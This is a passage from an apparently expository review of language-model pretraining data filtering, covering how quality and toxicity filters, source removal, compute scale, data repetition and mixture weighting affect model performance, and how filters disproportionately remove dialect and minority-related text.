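Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had, if anything, slightly higher quality scores than the rest, so a quality filter may not remove many of them. The high-toxicity documents were also much longer, averaging 2.5 times the usual length in C4 and 3.5 times in The Pile.

The books in The Pile largely explain this. Their prose is edited and readable, but they had far more profane and sexual content than the other sources, because novels contain swearing, insults and sex. Their high quality scores also partly reflect the classifier's training, which used books as examples of good text. A novel therefore scores well for resembling a book, even if its language is profane or sexual.

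News articles can also score high on both quality and toxicity. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, a 2024 study from Nvidia, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues classified the pages in more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots by subject, quality and toxicity. Pages on sensitive subjects had the third-highest share of high-quality text of any subject, and most were news articles on topics such as war and protests. Parmar and colleagues suggest that toxicity filters made models less accurate in earlier work because they removed some of this high-quality text.

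Longpre and colleagues found that biomedical papers, other academic papers and computer code had low quality scores. This is probably due to the reference set rather than the text, because the classifier looks only at words, and Wikipedia articles and novels contain few of the terms in a pharmacology paper and almost none of the symbols in a program. When Parmar and colleagues used a classifier trained on labeled web pages, science, health and law had the largest shares of high-quality text. The two studies scored different documents, but the contrast shows how much a quality score can depend on the chosen examples. Longpre and colleagues warn that a filter based on too narrow a definition of quality may remove a lot of useful specialist web text.

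Despite those low scores, quality filtering helped most with academic and biomedical questions, which improved by 6.4% and 6.1% under the mildest filter. The category labels are misleading, because three of the four biomedical tests consist of school science questions, and the same three appear in the academic category. Pages that resemble an encyclopedia are good preparation for questions like these, so the gains provide little evidence about whether a filtered model understands research papers.

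### Removing whole sources

Longpre and colleagues also sorted The Pile's sources into nine groups and trained nine models, leaving out a different group each time. The changes are again percentages relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

| Source removed | Share of text | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
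| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Legal text and patents | 9% | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Chat logs, emails and subtitles | 1% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

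Removing Common Crawl reduced performance the most, partly because it was the largest source. But removing books, which made up 7% of the text, reduced performance by 2.7%, while removing the much larger collection of code and mathematics had almost no negative effect. Longpre and colleagues attribute the value of books and web pages to their variety, and recommend including as many sources as possible.

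A varied source can be more useful than a specialized one, even in the specialized source's own field. Removing Common Crawl lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, but removing academic papers raised them by 2.2%. This is likely because web pages cover most of the material on school exams, whereas research papers cover material that never appears on them. Removing biomedical papers, however, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%.

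These results depend heavily on the choice of tests. None of the 27 tests required the model to write a program or follow a research-level argument, so code and academic papers predictably appeared dispensable. Developers would probably be making a mistake if they dropped either on this evidence.

The most relevant result for building an allowlist is that common-sense scores fell by 8.0% without Common Crawl, the largest drop in any category for any source. The Comma models, which were trained only on openly licensed text, were also weak on everyday situations. These two quite different experiments suggest that models learn things from the ordinary web that they do not learn from books, papers and reference works.

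Removing a whole source is a cruder way to reduce toxic output than filtering for toxicity. Removing all the books from The Pile, 7% of its text, reduced toxic generation by 6.2%. A toxicity filter that removed 9% of the text reduced toxic generation by 18.1%, and it harmed the model's ability to identify toxic text slightly less.

### Default or attribute

In the main comparison, the allowlist did better on question answering and the blocklist did better on toxic output. These results may not be due to the type of list, because the filters also judged different attributes, quality and toxicity. That difference is enough to explain most of the results, since removing abusive pages should reduce abusive output whether or not the filter keeps pages that nobody has judged.

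The inverse filters help separate the effect of filtering for quality or toxicity from the effect of using an allowlist or a blocklist. The inverse quality filter works like a blocklist because it removes pages that resemble its reference set and keeps those that resemble nothing in it. The inverse toxicity filter works like an allowlist because it keeps only pages that at least slightly resemble abuse, though a weak one, since only 8% of C4 scored too low to pass. For each attribute, then, one filter tended to drop unfamiliar text and the other tended to keep it. Question answering improved with the filters that dropped it and got worse with those that kept it, apart from a gain of 0.2% with the mildest toxicity filter.

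This pattern is only weak evidence that rejecting text by default is better, because reversing a filter also changes which *familiar* pages it removes. The inverse quality filter discarded the most encyclopedic quarter of C4, which would hurt a model's general knowledge under any default. The inverse toxicity filter may have removed mostly bland pages that a model can learn little from, such as product listings, although the paper does not describe them.

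Removing sources from The Pile does not test the default treatment of unexamined sources either. All nine groups are known, so blocking the books leaves the same data as allowing the other eight groups. The two rules would differ only if a tenth, unexamined source were added.

Researchers have also kept the default fixed and varied the attribute being filtered. *Deep Ignorance* argues that excluding text gives lasting protection against dangerous scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. Both kinds of filter are blocklists, so the difference must come from what they exclude or how models learn it.

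No published study appears to filter on the same attribute while changing only whether documents are kept or removed by default. In a 2024 survey of the field, Albalak and colleagues described studies of toxicity filters' effects as limited. Training many models is expensive, so Longpre and colleagues could afford only one run per filter. They were also unable to release their models or code, which makes their work harder to extend.

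A single score with a single cutoff cannot test the difference between an allowlist and a blocklist, because both would keep the same documents. An experimenter would have to sort documents into three groups: those a classifier recognizes as harmless, those it recognizes as harmful, and those unlike anything in its training data. The allowlist model would train only on the recognized harmless documents, and the blocklist model on a mixture of these and the unfamiliar ones. The two training sets would contain the same amount of text, and neither would include the recognized harmful documents. Any difference between the models beyond chance would then come from the unfamiliar documents, the only ones the two methods treat differently.

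## How the best amount of filtering changes with computing power

The experiments on C4 trained every model with the same amount of computing power, so they can't show whether a filter that suits a small model also suits a large one. Later studies suggest that the optimal quality filter often becomes less strict as computing power increases, and that with enough computing power, it may be best not to filter for quality at all.

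These studies measure computing in operations, the individual additions and multiplications of a training run. A run takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) expresses *D* as the number of unique tokens multiplied by the number of passes over them. A strict filter makes each training step more useful but leaves fewer unique tokens. A developer who has enough computing power to process more tokens than the filter leaves must either repeat the approved text or admit weaker text.

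Large models reach this point quickly. The DCLM filter leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens from a crawl of 240 trillion. A common rule of thumb is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing power. At that ratio, a model with 1 trillion parameters would go through the DCLM text more than five times. Many developers train for much longer than the rule suggests.

In an early study, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao found that aggressive filtering can make a language model worse. Gao suspected Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues argued that choosing a filtering threshold requires knowing the computing budget. In their experiments on models that match images to captions, looser filters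 did better once training was long enough to repeat the data many times.

### How often text can be repeated

Stricter filtering leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it more during training, which limits how strictly they can filter. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that the benefit of repetition starts to shrink after about four passes.

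How many times training data can be repeated without much harm depends on the type of model. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary "dense" models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small sub-networks. Many recent large models use the mixture-of-experts design because it saves computing. Dense models with 80 million parameters could repeat their data about eight times with little harm, but repetition began to harm mixture-of-experts models that used as many parameters per token at four passes. At 32 passes they did worse than the dense models, though they had done better on fresh text. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the damage, but no remedy matched new text.

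The same study tested the trade-off between quality and repetition. Because the DCLM pipeline shrinks a crawl about fortyfold, Jha and colleagues compared one pass over unfiltered text with 32 passes over DCLM text, and the unfiltered text gave better results. With equal repetition, the filtered text was always better, so they expect the best choice to be a moderate filter with a few repeats.

Repetition does less harm when only part of the training text repeats. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed unrepeated web pages with a small collection of code, mathematics, encyclopedia articles or medical text, which they repeated up to seven times. The best number of repeats was about five for mathematics and lower for the other subjects. It was generally higher for text that is easy for a model to predict. It also rose slightly with model size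 when the total amount of training text grew in proportion, but fell with model size when that total stayed fixed.

Repeated text can waste computing power even when it is a small part of the training data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes this effect in models with up to 344 million parameters, when repeated text made up a tenth of what they processed. It adds that people could use such findings to justify harsher filtering, and might discard useful text in less common languages because it looks repetitive.

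### A formula for the share to keep

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share of data to keep rises with computing power even when there is enough text that no model repeats its data. The researchers used a quality filter with a reference set of questions from 10 standard tests, excluding those used to evaluate the models. They ranked 10 million web documents by similarity to each question and scored each document by its best rank across the questions. They then trained a fastText classifier to recognize the top tenth and used it to score the rest of the crawl.

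They applied this filter to Nemotron-CC, a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens of web pages and machine-rewritten pages, and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of it. The top 3% was best for the smallest budgets, and looser settings overtook it as computing increased. The best percentage to keep, *F*, for a budget of *C* operations was roughly

*F*(*C*) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25.

For a budget of 10²³ operations, *C*^0.25 is 10^5.75, or about 562,000. Multiplying this by 4 × 10⁻⁵ gives 22%, and the closest tested setting is 30%. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the best share by 10^0.25, or about 1.8.

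For a different starting corpus, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the formula was 6 × 10⁻³ × *C*^0.14, which grows more slowly. The table lists the percentages from both formulas.

| Operations | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |
| 10²⁶ | over 100% | 26% |

The bottom row shows why the formulas shouldn't be trusted too far. At 10²⁶ operations, the best choice is to keep all the data according to one formula and to discard three quarters of it according to the other. The largest models behind the formulas used 6 × 10²¹ operations, so even the figures for 10²³ are predictions.

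Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how clean the corpora were to begin with. Models trained on all of Nemotron-CC did better than models trained on all of DCLM-RefinedWeb, so Nemotron-CC probably contains less text worth removing. Neither corpus is a raw crawl. DCLM-RefinedWeb holds 24 trillion tokens, a tenth of the crawl it came from, so its top 10% is about 1% of that crawl.

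The formulas also assume that the developer makes the model larger as the budget grows. When the researchers held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer, the best share rose much more slowly, and 30% did not overtake 10% at any budget below 10²⁴ operations. A company that trains a small model for very long so that it can run efficiently on a phone should probably keep a strict filter.

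The best strictness also depends on the goal. In a larger comparison, with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, selecting the top 10% of DCLM-RefinedWeb raised the average score on the 10 targeted tests from 63.3 to 66.5. On 39 other tests, the average was 44.2 with or without selection. Targeting those 39 tests instead improved scores on them, but the models then needed at least twice as much computing as unfiltered models to reach the same accuracy on PIQA, the test of physical common sense, and also needed more on HellaSwag. The openly licensed Comma models were weak on the same two tests, which suggests that approving text for its resemblance to exams can remove everyday material that helps models on such tests.

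### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked which text produces the best model with unlimited computing power. They defined a dataset's value as the lowest loss that a model of any size, trained on it for any length of time, can reach. They could not test every model size and training time on a whole crawl, so they trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens.

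The main comparison applied five filters from the *DataComp-LM* pipeline to the smallest sample. A stricter filter therefore left a smaller corpus, as it would in practice.

| Filter | Pages that pass | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Contain at least two uses of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Have few repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Score as English on a classifier | 28.2% |
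| RefinedWeb | Pass these three filters and other simple rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pass RefinedWeb, are not duplicates and score high for quality | 2.1% |

The smallest model clearly did better with filtering. After 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes over the sample, the version trained on unfiltered text was still behind those trained with the four looser filters and showed no sign of catching up. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point earlier.

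Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three clean collections (C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbooks and stories), which should have favored filtering. They saw similar but noisier patterns on multiple-choice tests. It is especially surprising that large models predicted English text better when trained on the whole sample, even though nearly three quarters of it failed the English filter.

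This is at least partly because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore applied the DCLM filter to a larger crawl to get 100 million tokens, slightly more than RefinedWeb had. Training on the unfiltered sample still gave better results, though that sample was nearly seven times as large. The experiment shows that a developer with a fixed crawl and plenty of computing power can gain from the rejected pages, though a rejected page may be less useful than an approved one.

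It also doesn't support blocklists over allowlists. The unfiltered sample did better than data from the repetition filter, which removes text with a known fault, and from the English and DCLM filters, which keep only text that meets their criteria.

Unfiltered text takes longer to overtake filtered text when the crawl is larger. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large required about 150 times as much training. For a model with 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

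### Why large models tolerate junk

To test how much junk a model could tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of worthless text to the smallest sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they took additional web pages and shuffled the words. The researchers added up to eight times as much shuffled text as real text.

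Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the 15-million-parameter model. With 330 million parameters, the damage from random strings mostly disappeared, and shuffled pages helped. After about 11 billion training tokens, every mixture with shuffled pages did better than the original sample alone, except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as original text, which was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page about tides still has "moon" and "sea" near each other, so a model can learn that the words are related. The only lasting harm from shuffling was that the model predicted the first word of a document slightly worse, because no earlier text showed whether the document was shuffled.

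Mohri and colleagues explain the role of size with a simple mathematical model. Suppose that a network has to learn several tasks, such as predicting prose and predicting spam, and can tell from the input which task it faces. The network is a matrix of rank *r*, which means in effect that it has room for *r* independent patterns. Each task adds one pattern, whose strength σ depends on how common the task is and how large its outputs are. With the patterns sorted from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

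σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + unavoidable noise.

A network of rank *r* learns the *r* strongest patterns and misses the rest. For example, suppose spam has strength 4 and prose has strength 3. A network of rank 1 learns the spam and misses the prose, which adds 3² = 9 to its loss. Filtering out the spam lets it learn the prose instead. A network of rank 2 learns both, so filtering doesn't help.

This fits the finding that junk harmed only the small models. However, the mathematical model assumes unlimited data and tasks that never overlap. It also shows only that junk can become harmless and doesn't explain why junk would help.

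The larger network avoids damage by learning the unwanted task separately rather than ignoring it. By the same reasoning, a model large enough to train on abusive pages without losing general ability has probably learned to write abuse.

### False text and harmful text

A large model can separate spam from prose because they look different, but it has more trouble separating a false statement from a true one that looks just like it. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough of its training text names the wrong city.

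In a second mathematical model, filtering helps in such cases only if correct pages pass the filter more often than incorrect ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 pages on a question are correct. A filter that keeps 20% of the correct pages and 10% of the incorrect ones leaves 18 correct and 1 incorrect, which raises the correct share to 95%. If those rates were reversed, it would leave 9 correct and 2 incorrect, and the share would fall to 82%. A quality classifier that gives high scores to an encyclopedic style could easily lower the correct share on a subject where the false pages are well written.

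To estimate how common false text is, Mohri and colleagues used rare keywords to search the crawl for pages related to exam questions on world religions, astronomy, college biology and medical genetics. They then used a language model to classify each page as supporting or contradicting the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1, but the ratio could be much worse for subjects that attract organized misinformation, such as vaccines.

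None of these experiments tested safety. Neither Mohri and colleagues' models nor those behind the two formulas received any alignment tuning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post on using loss to compare advanced systems, that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to be harmless, among other things. A lower loss therefore cannot be used to predict how well that stage will work.

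More computing power seems to have a different effect when a filter is meant to remove an ability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained without text on a chosen subject fell further behind unfiltered models on that subject as computing power increased. The advantage of removing junk, by contrast, shrank and then reversed. A developer who drops quality filters because the model is large would still have reason to keep filters for harmful text.

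### How far away the crossing point is

Mohri and colleagues estimated how much computing power a developer would need for the whole 240-trillion-token crawl to produce a better model than its RefinedWeb version. They fitted one trend to the crossing points assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, and another assuming four passes over the crawl. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations.

The two estimates describe very different models. By the 6*ND* rule, 10³⁰ operations at 600 tokens per parameter would imply about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes over the crawl. With only four passes, the same compute would imply about 170 trillion parameters.

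No known training run comes close to the estimated crossing point. The largest, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The crossing point is 2,000 times higher. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, or less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that IT之家 covered in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most developers keep such figures secret, so there may be larger runs.

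Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030, nearly five years after Grok 4. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast, in which runs reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computing, which could weaken the incentive to keep increasing computing this quickly.

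The estimate is shaky because it extends trends from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a crawl 24,000 times as large. All the models were dense, and Jha and colleagues' results suggest that mixture-of-experts models would respond differently to so many passes over the same data. The crawl also predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text, which is more common in newer crawls and may or may not be harmful. For now, developers have good reason to loosen their quality filters as their models grow, but little reason to remove them.

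### Weighting text instead of discarding it

A developer can also avoid choosing a single cutoff by keeping nearly everything and varying how often the model sees each kind of text. Ettinger and colleagues did this by repeating their best pages, although they still discarded the worst. The Marin project, which builds open language models, sets the frequencies by experiment.

The pipeline in Held (2026), *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, starts with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. The developers accept a dataset only if it has a broadly permissive license or its creator explicitly allows training. They remove 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and a much smaller amount of text that overlaps with tests. An embedding model then assigns each document to one of 40 topics, and a quality scorer places it in one of five bands. The cutoffs between bands differ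 for prose, code and mathematics, so that a program doesn't rank low just because it doesn't read like prose.

This produces 200 groups. The developers trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the groups and scored each model on a set of tests. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the scores from each group's share of the mixture, and used it to choose the shares for the large model.

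A group's size and its share of the training tokens determine how often the model sees it. Suppose a group of excellent chemistry pages holds 10 billion tokens and makes up 0.5% of a 10-trillion-token run. The model will process 50 billion tokens of chemistry, or five passes over the group. If a huge group of mediocre shopping pages had the same share, the model might see only a small fraction of its text. Held argues that some low-quality documents are worth including because much of what a model encounters in use will be messy.

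This changes how Marin's pipeline treats unusual text. It assigns even an unfamiliar document to a group, and the model may train on that document if the group's share is above zero. However, the datasets had to pass an allowlist based on licensing, and most of the text comes from a few large organizations that had often filtered it already, so the pages they rejected aren't in any group.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) uses a similar method, called Olmix. Ai2 reports that the resulting mixture scored 12% better on tests than unweighted data and used data three times as efficiently. These results compare weighting only with no weighting, not with a well-chosen filter.

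Developers who choose data weights with small models may give weak but varied groups of text too little weight for a large model, because small models do best on strictly selected text. The number of repeats seems safer to transfer from small models to large ones. Li and colleagues found that an amount of repetition that did not harm a small model was unlikely to harm a larger one, as long as both trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

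## Dialects, minority groups and unfamiliar inputs

Developers usually judge a filter by scores on exam-style questions and by loss on clean text. A model can improve on both and still get worse at text that neither includes, such as a tweet in African American English, a web page that switches between English and Polish, or a sentence about a gay couple. Researchers have repeatedly shown that filters remove some people's writing more often than other people's. Fewer experiments test whether models trained on the filtered data handle that writing worse. The main ones date from 2021 and used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

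### What blocklists remove

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without its word list. Because they did not know who had written each document, they estimated its variety of English with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets, which links words to the racial and ethnic makeup of the places people tweeted from. The word list removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans speak. It removed 32% of documents in Hispanic-aligned English but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list contains a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, and it filters out documents containing that word regardless of who wrote them.

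The list also removed a larger share of pages that mention sexual orientation than of pages that mention race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 documents containing "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore text that the list was meant to catch, but the exceptions included discussions of same-sex marriage.

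The 42% figure depends on a dialect detector that makes many mistakes. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked texts from C4 that the same detector had labeled. They found recognizable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the detector gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

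The finding probably still holds after this correction. Deas and colleagues also searched for 17 grammatical constructions, such as the missing "is" in "he at home", and every one was rarer after word-list filtering. This check still depends partly on the detector, because they searched only text that it had already picked out at a lower threshold.

They then measured 12 corpora with the detector. It labeled 0.18% of the documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-V2 as African American English, about 0.03% in FineWeb, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset of FineWeb that an educational classifier kept. The classifier therefore cut the share roughly thirtyfold, whereas C4's word list cut it from 0.11% to 0.07%. The classifier was also much stricter, and people seldom write teaching material in dialect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting text by default. It does show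 that a filter not aimed at offensive words can remove more dialect than one that is.

Loosening the filters alone would not give a model good examples of everyday speech. Some of the African American English that Deas and colleagues found was song lyrics, and some came from companies' social media accounts. Ratings by native speakers suggest that more than a quarter of the African American English in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, although the raters agreed very little about which texts were unsuitable or stereotyped.

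Filters can remove text about a group as well as text by its members. In the experiment with seven filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier matched the people named in web pages to Wikidata and sorted them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes ethnic minorities in Western countries. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
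|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

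Most of the blocklists removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while the quality classifiers did the opposite. Part of the blocklists' bias comes from filtering pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the removed mentions of Western women. A developer who wants to exclude pornography would not count those removals as errors. The study covers only people notable enough to appear in Wikidata.

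### Whose writing passes a quality filter

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, researchers in 2022 ran their rebuilt GPT-3 filter over 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this question because they all belong to one genre, while their ZIP codes and counties reveal a lot about the surrounding community. A regression on 968 of the schools estimated the effect of each local characteristic with the others held constant. On a scale of 0 to 100, a school's average score rose by one point with any of these:

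- 14 percentage points more urban residents in the county
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- a doubling of home values
- a quadrupling of school size

Each effect is small, but the same places often have several of these advantages. Suppose one school has 2,000 students and is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another has 250 students and is in an entirely rural county, in an area where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts that the first school would score about 14 points higher, with 6.9 points from location, 3.0 from home values, 2.4 from education and 1.8 from size. Under GPT-3's random admission rule, a page that scored 0.44 would have a 1.8% chance of admission, compared with 0.8% for a page that scored 0.30.

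However, these factors explain only 14% of the variation among schools. Subject matter may account for some of the rest. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports 25 points higher. Articles written in the first or second person scored about 5 points lower.

The researchers found little sign that the score tracked quality in any other sense that might make such preferences defensible. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the question a candidate had answered predicted the score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning nonfiction and lower than amateur fan fiction.

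*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a broader sample of the web than school newspapers, with 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. The researchers extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location from that description, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. For each classifier, they simulated a strict filter that keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages and a lenient one that drops only the bottom 10%. If a classifier treated all occupations alike, the strict filter would keep 10% of each occupation's pages and the lenient one would drop 10%.

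| Reference set | Occupation favored by the strict filter | Occupation hit by the lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | Correspondents, 38% kept | Home inspectors, 33% dropped |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers, 43% kept | Home inspectors, 31% dropped |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% kept | Quilters, 25% dropped |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% kept | Wedding planners, 21% dropped |

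Lucy and colleagues found in a regression that a site's subject generally affected its quality score more than its owner's region did. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but there was no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores. Individuals did better than organizations under every filter, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organizations can pay editors. Gopher's rules, for instance, which check features such as length, repetition and common words, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations'.

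Location mattered more for the filters that identify English, which are also allowlists. CLD2, a widely used filter, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Pages from Asia scored lowest on every such filter, even after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject. Some of these pages were in English but contained names of products, people or places that caused the filter to make errors. Others mixed two languages or gave the same content in both. The true effect may be larger, because the study began with pages that another filter had scored as probably English.

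### From the corpus to the model

None of these studies trained a language model on the filtered text. Dodge and colleagues wrote that removing text by and about minorities would directly cause models to perform poorly on such text, but they inferred this from the corpus.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested the inference directly for a toxicity filter. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus. They compared each model's loss on various kinds of text with that of a model trained on all of C4.

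The model trained on all of C4 was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than white-aligned tweets, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77 (perplexities of about 250 and 120). Toxicity filtering raised the loss on both kinds of tweet, but more on African American English. It also raised the loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses more than on those about actors, although the two had been almost equal before (3.414 and 3.412). Before filtering, the loss was lower on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans, but filtering raised it more than for any other ethnic group.

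The strictest filter made the model worse overall, to roughly the level of a 417-million-parameter model trained on all of C4. Welbl and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a random 22% of C4, so having less text may explain part of the decline. But less text alone would not obviously cause a gap between actresses and actors.

Filtering made the models less toxic for both African American English and white-aligned prompts, but it also made them worse at predicting African American English. Human raters scored the toxicity of 100 continuations for each model and dialect from 0 to 1. The strictest filter lowered the average score from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned prompts.

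Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they detoxified a GPT-2 model that was already trained. They either trained it further on harmless comments, steered its output in one of two ways, or generated ten continuations and chose the least toxic. To separate the effect of dialect from that of content, they measured perplexity on pairs of harmless tweets, one in African American English and the other its white-aligned equivalent. Perplexity is derived from loss and rises as predictions get worse.

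One steering method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With the other, GeDi, stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts per dialect with GPT-2's own. They rated the detoxified models worse on African American English prompts at staying on topic, writing fluently and matching the style.

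Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. The same explanation fits the pretraining filter that Welbl and colleagues tested. It suggests that the fault lies in how toxicity is measured rather than in the blocklist's default of keeping whatever it doesn't flag. An allowlist that approved only text with low toxicity scores would make the same errors.

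Loss can also hide a bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that screen a model's output. If such a filter lets every possible document through with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a document of *n* tokens can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / *n* per token.

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the documents a model writes about actresses. Then ε is 0.01, and the loss on a 100-token document rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046. A user would soon notice that the model hardly ever wrote about actresses, but the loss would barely change. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but a small gap is not evidence of fairness.

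### Rare domains, smaller languages and messy prompts

Dialect is only one kind of unfamiliar input. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured perplexity on 546 domains, including academic fields, Reddit forums and programming languages. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters under the same conditions, each on a different corpus. Three corpora came only from Common Crawl (C4, the English part of its multilingual version, and RefinedWeb). The other three (The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma) added sources such as books, papers and code. The models trained only on Common Crawl did unusually badly in many domains, and in some of these, more training did not consistently improve their predictions.

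A text's formatting can affect perplexity as much as its subject. The same model had a perplexity of 14 on Dolma's collection of academic papers and 391,171 on an overlapping collection in RedPajama, which was processed differently. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would have produced a perplexity of only about 50,000 on the second collection.

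The six corpora differ in their sources, filters and formatting, so the results can't show which filter is best. They suggest that a web crawl does not cover everything, even if developers keep most of its unusual pages. Developers may get more breadth by adding whole approved sources than by loosening the filter on a web crawl.

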